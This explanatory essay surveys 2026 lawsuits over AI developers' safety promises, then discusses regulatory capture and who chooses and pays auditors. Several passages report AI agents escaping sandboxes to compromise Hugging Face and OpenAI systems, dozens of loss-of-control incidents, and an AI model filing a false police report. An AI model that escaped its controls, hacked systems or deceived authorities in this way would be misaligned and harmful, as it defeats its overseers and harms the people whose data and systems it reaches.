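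| Case | Legal claim | Promise at issue | Remedy sought | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI (November 16) | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Assurances about secure, monitored testing | Changes to its practices, penalties, profits | No reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers (November 12) | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | None in particular | Freeze on more capable models | No reported ruling |
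| Eight states v. OpenAI (October 14) | Mainly consumer protection | Claims that ChatGPT is safe, and a pledge of computing power for safety research | Penalties, limits on self-improving models | No reported ruling |
| *Buist v. Anthropic* (September 18) | Antitrust | Statements about slowing down | Triple damages, injunction | No reported ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI (June 1) | Mainly consumer protection | Claims that ChatGPT is safe | No new models without outside oversight, among other things | Motion pending in mid-November |
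| The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI (February) | SB 53 | Safeguards against misbehaving models | Action by the Attorney General | No penalty announced |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* (2024) | Breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment | OpenAI's founding mission | Money, reversal of the restructuring | Musk lost in May |

### California's case against OpenAI

California comes closest to asking a court to enforce safety promises. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitored them closely. The California Attorney General alleges that these assurances were misleading. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

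OpenAI accepts part of this account. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that on August 26 the company acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the intrusion had reached five customer datasets. But no court has decided what OpenAI's staff knew in advance, or whether the company's public statements were false when it made them.

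An escape doesn't prove that OpenAI lied about its sandboxes, since an honest company can overestimate its own security. However, California doesn't have to prove a lie, because under its Unfair Competition Law a business can be liable for statements that were likely to deceive the public even if it believed them. This helps catch companies that avoid finding out whether their assurances are true, but a developer could also be penalized for an honest mistake.

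One allegation should be fairly easy to check. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The public list was misleading if OpenAI presented it as complete, but the state has a much weaker point if OpenAI said that these were the most serious incidents.

California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each time a company made a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on roughly that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Because the possible penalties vary so widely, OpenAI might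 want to settle even if it had a good defence.

The court orders California seeks against OpenAI could matter more than the money. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it works. The nuisance claim allows broader orders than the deception claim. If the judge found only deception, he or she could tell OpenAI to correct its statements, and the company might comply by promising less. A finding of public nuisance could lead to an order to make its testing safe, regardless of what it had promised.

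California courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already in people's houses, and the companies had to pay to find and remove it. To prevent a future cyberattack, a judge would have to order OpenAI to test its models in a particular way, and might have to update the order every few months.

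OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. The nonprofits' complaint partly supports his first point, since it also describes an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But similar problems at competitors don't excuse a developer that misled people. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes Bonta's simpler view of the law: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards".

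A year earlier, in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now alleges that OpenAI has a culture of putting growth ahead of safety. The concessions may have been too weak, or he may have learned more since.

Attorney General Bonta may still not know much about what happened inside OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for evidence at the end of September, less than seven weeks before he sued. He complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, he has accused the company before seeing most of its internal records. The lawsuit should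 give him better access to them, and some of his allegations may not hold up.

### Other states ask for more

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, five months before California did. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), his main allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave suicide instructions to children. Uthmeier also accuses OpenAI of ignoring repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

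The case began with a product already in use, but Florida went further in September and filed a motion to stop OpenAI's work on new models unless someone outside the company oversaw it. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters report, says the motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had added safeguards. It also said it would rather work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI restarted training in October, so a judge would now have to look at the new safeguards as well as the old ones.

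Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Most of the claims are about harm to users, particularly children, and the collection of their data. The states also cite the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas has brought a similar consumer-protection case, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

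The eight states do accuse OpenAI of breaking one specific safety promise, a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. They appear to mean its July 2023 announcement that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. A court could check this claim against the company's records, which makes it much better than a general complaint about recklessness. But OpenAI could reply that the four years haven't ended, and that it promised a share only of what it had in 2023. If its computing power has grown fiftyfold since then, the pledge covers 0.4 percent of what it has now.

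The states ask for far more than OpenAI pledged. They want an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to ensure this, so taken literally, the order would ban developing such models. That may be good policy, but it would be odd for a county court in Nebraska to adopt it for the whole world in a consumer-protection case.

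Counting Florida, nine state courts will consider nearly the same claims, and OpenAI would have to win in all of them to avoid such an order. If each judge independently had a 10 percent chance of granting one, the chance of at least one order would be 61 percent. Appeals courts could narrow an order, but OpenAI can't train a separate model for each state, so the strictest order would largely determine what it can do.

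### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

The four nonprofits ask for even more. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into such systems.

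Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. The last is at least close to something the law already forbids.

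No developer has promised to refrain from all of this, and most have announced plans to build artificial general intelligence. The nonprofits rely on the companies' warnings instead. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

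These are serious admissions, and a developer that says its product might kill everyone can't complain when people sue, but they are a poor guide to what a court should order. Amodei's figure is about the future of AI as a whole, and he might think a freeze on Anthropic alone would make the outcome worse. Freezing all five defendants would avoid that problem among them but leave Chinese developers free to continue. A freeze would also keep a safer model off the market if that model were more capable than the one it replaced.

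The groups must also show that they have standing. California's law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms the companies threaten to cause (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). This argument is plausible because in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on the basis that the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to an Aetna policy that threatened the association's mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

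Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other campaigns, could probably show that work on AI displaced something else. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because warning people about AI is its normal work. All four nonprofits would have had more trouble in federal court, which may be one reason they sued in a state court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that doctors opposed to an abortion drug could not obtain standing by spending money to campaign against it.

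Even a plaintiff with standing can ask for something that a court shouldn't decide. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. California judges can decline to hear an unfair-competition claim if deciding it would require them to set complicated economic policy that belongs to a legislature or an agency. Similarly, when several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance, the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which was better equipped to do it.

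The nonprofits reasonably reply that no agency has been given the job of regulating AI. If judges leave the matter to regulators who have no power to act, nobody will consider whether the danger is acceptable. Still, a judge who agreed to decide would have to weigh the whole benefit of more capable AI against the chance of disaster. A narrower order would be easier to justify, such as one that stopped a company from testing hacking agents on any machine with a route to the internet.

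Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), an advocacy group that litigates, signed the complaint alongside Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's Attorney General until January 2026. With lawyers like these, the companies can't assume that the case is only a publicity exercise, although publicity must be one of its aims.

### The antitrust case against slowing down

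Some plaintiffs want AI developers to slow down, but those in *Buist v. Anthropic* are suing because they say the developers agreed to do so. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in federal court, and hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

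The case relies on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate on slowing down, and the heads of the other three AI businesses responded favourably the same day. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies made an agreement that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses.

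Amodei had written that some of these conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver from the government. Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's caution as evidence that the companies knew the law might forbid such conversations, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

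It is far from certain that any of this was an agreement. Four executives can each say that slowing down is a good idea without promising one another anything, and a company that pauses on its own doesn't break the Sherman Act. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good Claude would have been without the slowdown. But triple damages make even a small loss expensive. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for four months, the companies would owe $240 million. (These numbers are invented.)

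If the developers had an agreement, safety may be a weak defence. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering produced dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. The developers could distinguish their case by showing that they agreed only on safety standards, which courts generally treat more leniently.

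The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI. He has a point, because companies that agree on precautions can also agree to drop them, and the public has no say in either decision.

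All four groups of defendants in *Buist* are also defendants in the nonprofits' case, so one court could order them to stop while another punished them for agreeing to stop. They could still obey both courts, because the Sherman Act forbids a private agreement to stop, and a developer that halts under a court order isn't making one. Each developer could also slow down on its own.

Developers are least willing to slow down alone, so the antitrust case threatens the promises they are most likely to keep, which are promises to slow down together. In Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, pledges worked because they took effect only when both competitors made them. Two real companies that did this would have a written agreement to restrain competition. Anthropic's current policy avoids the problem by making some of its delays depend on what competitors do, without asking for their consent.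 But the company may have to talk to competitors to find out whether their safeguards are any good, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would want to read those conversations.

### A watchdog and a rival

The first public test of SB 53 came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

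OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't do. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it.

This dispute is more useful than most of the others because it concerns one model, one safeguard and one sentence. The Midas Project couldn't take it to court because only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53. His office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The title of his November complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. He could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the unfair-competition claim, because that law covers any unlawful business practice.

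An enforcer could settle such disputes by reading an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as courts do with insurance policies. That would encourage developers to write clearly, but it would also sometimes punish them for drafting mistakes. In this case, it might have required safeguards that the model didn't need.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded and given tens of millions of dollars. He now runs SpaceX, whose AI division competes with OpenAI. He argued that OpenAI had betrayed its mission of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, and asked for as much as $134 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

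The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk had an obvious interest in weakening a rival, but a rival also has the money and patience to find evidence that a charity couldn't afford to look for. The public learned more about how OpenAI is run from this failed lawsuit than from many official reviews. For example, Musk's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, about a 52-page memo to OpenAI's board in which he had criticised Altman's honesty.

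### What happened when lawmakers restricted private suits

California used to let anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public, even someone who had lost nothing. Some lawyers turned this into a business. The best-known was the Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm. Around 2002 it sued more than 2,000 small businesses, many of them car repair shops and restaurants, often over trivial violations it had found on government websites. It then offered to drop each case for a few thousand dollars, less than a defence would cost.

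The state's Attorney General sued the firm under the same law, and the firm's three lawyers gave up their licences in 2003. So officials could punish the worst abuse without changing who could sue. But businesses campaigned for a broader fix, and in November 2004 about 59 percent of voters approved Proposition 64. Since then, private plaintiffs have had to show an injury and a loss of money or property. Attorneys general and other public prosecutors kept their powers.

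Proposition 64 would also have stopped at least one serious case about a company's public promises. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist who hadn't lost anything himself, sued Nike for allegedly lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed in 2002, ruling that Nike's factual statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech. The same reasoning may apply to a developer's blog post about its sandboxes.

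Someone like Kasky could still sue if he bought the shoes because of what Nike said. In 2011 the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by people who had bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A.", since they had paid for something they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Someone who chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's safety promises, and paid for a subscription, might therefore have standing, although he would have to show that he relied on them. It's usually easier to sue over ordinary advertising. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge has let a case go ahead over how much use Claude's expensive plans include.

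Congress made a similar change to securities law in 1995. Lawyers had been suing companies within days or even hours of a drop in the share price, often with little evidence of fraud, and companies settled to avoid the cost of producing documents. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, passed over President Clinton's veto, required plaintiffs to state specific facts that strongly suggested fraud. In most cases, it also barred them from demanding internal documents until a judge had decided that the claim could proceed.

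The reform discouraged good suits as well as bad ones. In 2009, Stephen Choi, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard compared cases from before and after the Act, judging which were nuisance suits by their outcomes. They found that lawyers became less likely to file both nuisance suits and the kind of suits that had previously won substantial settlements. The second effect was strongest where there was no obvious public sign of fraud, such as a company correcting its accounts.

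This is a concern for AI because a developer can break a promise without anyone outside noticing. Under the same rules, a plaintiff could have sued OpenAI after it announced the Hugging Face attack, but would have struggled to sue over incidents it hadn't disclosed. Strict requirements for private plaintiffs do less damage if somebody else, such as an attorney general with subpoena power, can look for hidden breaches.

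### Do companies that fear lawsuits promise less?

After the ruling in Kasky's case, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002 and limited what it said about the subject in California. It settled with Kasky in 2003 for $1.5 million, which went to an organisation that monitors factories, and resumed its public reports in 2005. The lawsuit was meant to make Nike more truthful, but for a few years it led the company to say less in public. That may still have been an improvement if the missing report would have been misleading.

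The 1995 reform provides better evidence because it affected many companies at once. It also protected companies from liability for forecasts that came with meaningful warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology and pharmaceutical companies published more forecasts after the reform, and that the increase was larger for those at greater risk of a lawsuit. This suggests that fear of liability had discouraged them from publishing forecasts. An AI developer's statement about what safeguards it will have next year is close to both a forecast and a promise.

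The same fear can make companies disclose more bad news. In 1994 the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner found that companies often announced large disappointments early, partly, he thought, to reduce the risk of being sued. Anthropic's warning about uninsurable catastrophes fits this pattern, because companies that sell shares to the public have good legal reasons to describe what could go wrong. The nonprofits then used the warning against Anthropic. If courts reward that tactic, lawyers will have to choose between warning investors too little and disclosing risks that others can use against the company.

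Developers show some signs of the same caution in their safety frameworks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now keep the document they wrote for regulators separate from their better-known policies. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI did not separate the two at first, and the Midas Project used the Preparedness Framework against it. Three months later, OpenAI published its weaker Frontier Governance Framework.

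The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much. OpenAI also needed a document for the EU's code of practice, and a company may reasonably want one text to satisfy the law and another to try out new ideas. It also isn't obvious that Anthropic dropped its pause in February because of lawsuits. Karnofsky gave other reasons, and SB 53's penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a pause.

Legal pressure has also produced new promises. OpenAI gave the attorneys general binding commitments in 2025 because it wanted to restructure, and after Florida's motion it said publicly that it wouldn't resume training without more safeguards. Companies seem willing to make specific promises when an enforcer has leverage over them, but they also seem to be getting more careful about open-ended promises that anyone might quote years later.

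A better test would compare developers above and below SB 53's revenue threshold. If the larger developers weakened their frameworks after January 2026 and similar smaller ones didn't, fear of enforcement would be a likely reason. But there are few companies to compare, and the largest also have the most dangerous models and the most expensive promises to keep.

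## How can an enforcer be captured, and by whom?

A developer that fears enforcement can promise less. It can also try to capture the enforcer, gradually getting it to serve the company's interests. Campaigns and governments can try to capture an enforcer for their own interests too. Bribery is the crudest method. Most of the others are legal, and an enforcer may not notice that they are working.

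### What counts as proof

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, blame weak standards of evidence. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- Say what the public interest is in the case at hand, specifically enough for someone else to show that the answer is wrong.
- Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
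- Show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the move.

Showing that a decision pleased the industry doesn't meet this standard, because the regulator may have made a mistake or the decision may have been good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to adopt the railways' point of view. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

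The public interest is the hardest part to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in what the legislature wrote into law. That helps with questions such as whether California makes developers follow their frameworks, as SB 53 requires, but much less with how strict a framework should be, since SB 53 leaves that to the developer.

California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI shows how hard it is to meet the test for capture. Attorney General Rob Bonta let the company restructure, and the company agreed to stay in the state. OpenAI clearly wanted the restructuring and worked for it. But to show that the deal moved away from the public interest, a critic would need to know what Bonta could have won in court instead. His lawsuit against OpenAI a year later is also evidence against any theory that the company controls him.

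Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely write down that they intend to mislead a regulator. An enforcer could therefore be captured even if the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it entirely. Capture can also be "corrosive", meaning companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, in which case abolishing the regulator would give the companies what they wanted.

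### Small groups with a lot at stake

The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He thought industries generally acquired regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. They could do this because they had fewer members than the public, and each member had more at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $200 million each and give 300 million people a benefit worth $5 each. The rule's total benefits of $1.5 billion would exceed its costs of $1 billion. But each developer would have good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would take the time to read a draft of it to gain $5.

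Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 the year before. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million, roughly what Britain spent to set up its AI Security Institute. The committee wants a light national framework in place of state laws. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

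People disagree about whether this money will make the rules stricter or looser. R Street, a free-market think tank, expects them to become too strict. It relies on the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that wanted bars closed on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers to sell more illegal alcohol. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists. Their sincere warnings would give political cover to large developers that want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

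An AI company could support regulation in order to burden start-ups, but SB 53 doesn't fit that theory well. Anthropic endorsed the bill, whose main duties fall only on the largest developers. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have asked for a law whose main duties also fell on smaller developers.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. They were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. Asked how the industry gained influence, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy such as lobbying, 10 influence over academics, and 9 control of information. The interviews can't establish whether the experts' suspicions are correct.

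New York's RAISE Act is a better test because its text changed while companies were lobbying against it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

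So the law moved towards what the industry had lobbied for, but it's less clear that lobbying was the main cause. Governor Hochul had other reasons to copy California, since companies find it easier to comply with two matching laws and the Trump administration was threatening to challenge stricter ones. At most this looks like weak capture, because New York still has a law that developers must follow. The industry also influenced lawmakers rather than an enforcer, though lawmakers decide what an enforcer can do.

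Leading the Future then chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Politicians elsewhere will have noticed, including attorneys general, whom voters elect in 43 states, and the threat of being targeted can influence even officials who would never take a bribe.

### Information, careers and outlook

An enforcer that gets its facts from a company tends to see the problem as the company presents it. This is a particular danger in AI because outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to examine a model closely. METR based its review of Anthropic's risk report on private data that Anthropic could have refused to share. An evaluator that wants such access again has a reason to soften its criticism. METR doesn't seem to have done so, since it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that the company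 hadn't announced. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access, but it still needs the developer's engineers to explain what they hand over.

Regulators may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. The temptation is serious because technical staff at the EU's AI Office could earn about ten times as much at a leading developer. But an ambitious official might instead be tough, to demonstrate their skill to potential employers.

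Evidence is mixed on whether enforcers who later take industry jobs are more lenient beforehand. In 2015, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the commission had generally been tougher than their colleagues, although there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. In 2016, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found that credit analysts who left to work for a company they had been rating tended to have inflated its rating shortly before leaving.

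The difference probably arises because defence law firms hire former government lawyers for their skill in enforcement cases, while companies hiring credit analysts favour those who rated them well. An AI Office evaluator who leaves for OpenAI is in much the same position as the credit analysts.

Officials can come to think like the people they regulate even when they aren't hoping for a job with them. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss count it as capture only if companies deliberately shaped the officials' thinking and the public suffered as a result. Their test seems right, since a regulator may agree with a company about a safeguard simply because the company has a good argument.

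AI evaluation is a small field in which many people share a background. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists have warned about AI for years, and several of Anthropic's founders and early investors had links to the movement. Critics could therefore suspect these evaluators of exaggerating the danger from AI or of favouring Anthropic. The ties alone don't show whether either is happening. A better test would be whether an evaluator's findings were harsher for some companies than for others with similar models.

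### When the company pays its auditor

The best evidence on capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could bar dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and everyone involved thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing their figures.

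Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
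- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, engineers secretly rechecked some of these plants too, and found that the old system was as bad as people had said. For particulates, a kind of air pollution, auditors had reported 93 percent of plants within the legal limit, including 73 percent just below it. The engineers found 59 percent of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

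Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from better auditors. But auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many plants as just under the particulate limit.

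Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The average drop was modest, but the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

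Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also suspect that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do less good if a reputation for leniency still brought an auditor more work.

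### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to Gujarat's old system. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division agreed to it on September 29, 2026. Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether they work, and create a board committee to consider the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

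On December 3, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

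| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat's experiment | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Presumably the developer |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | The regulator, on paper | Independent engineers | Nobody announced so far |
| Who acts on a bad report? | The regulator | The regulator | The developer's board |

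The Accord is weaker than Gujarat's old system in one respect, because the Gujarat regulator could close a plant. A developer's directors would still learn things from an honest audit that they might prefer not to know, and any warning of danger in it could be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. But a developer that wants a favorable report can look for an auditor likely to write one.

People who sell audits have complained about this too. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them. Both writers work for firms that could profit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the prices in Gujarat suggest the problem is real.

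R Street has more faith in the market. It argues that a private body that gives worthless assurances will lose credibility and then customers, and cites insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples. Rating agencies are a poor example because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top grades to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Insurers are a better one because they lose their own money if they underestimate a risk.

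AI audits differ from the plant audits in Gujarat in two ways that make it more important who chooses and pays the auditor. First, a biased AI audit is much harder to detect. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and expect a similar answer, so a large difference suggests cheating, but two honest AI auditors might disagree about whether a developer's controls are adequate. Second, the Accord has only six signatories. If they were an auditor's only clients and paid equal fees, losing one would cost it a sixth of its income, whereas an audit firm in Gujarat could replace one plant with another.

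### Advocates and their donors

Advocates can also capture an enforcer. Carpenter and Moss write mostly about capture by industry, but they note that activists may value safety or the environment more highly than the public does. A regulator that adopted the activists' priorities would raise too many false alarms, even if everyone involved was sincere.

When advocates enforce promises themselves by suing, their funders may influence which cases they bring. Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club took more than $25 million, mostly from people connected to the gas company Chesapeake Energy, for its campaign against coal. Gas competes with coal, so the donors stood to gain. The club already opposed coal, with good reason, so the money may not have changed its views, but it would have found suing Chesapeake awkward. The club stopped taking the money in 2010, and the public learned of the donations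 in 2012.

AI safety groups have similar conflicts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a major donor to AI safety nonprofits. A group that depends on him might hesitate to sue Anthropic. There's no sign of such hesitation among advocates in general, since the four nonprofits that asked for a freeze in November named Anthropic alongside its competitors.

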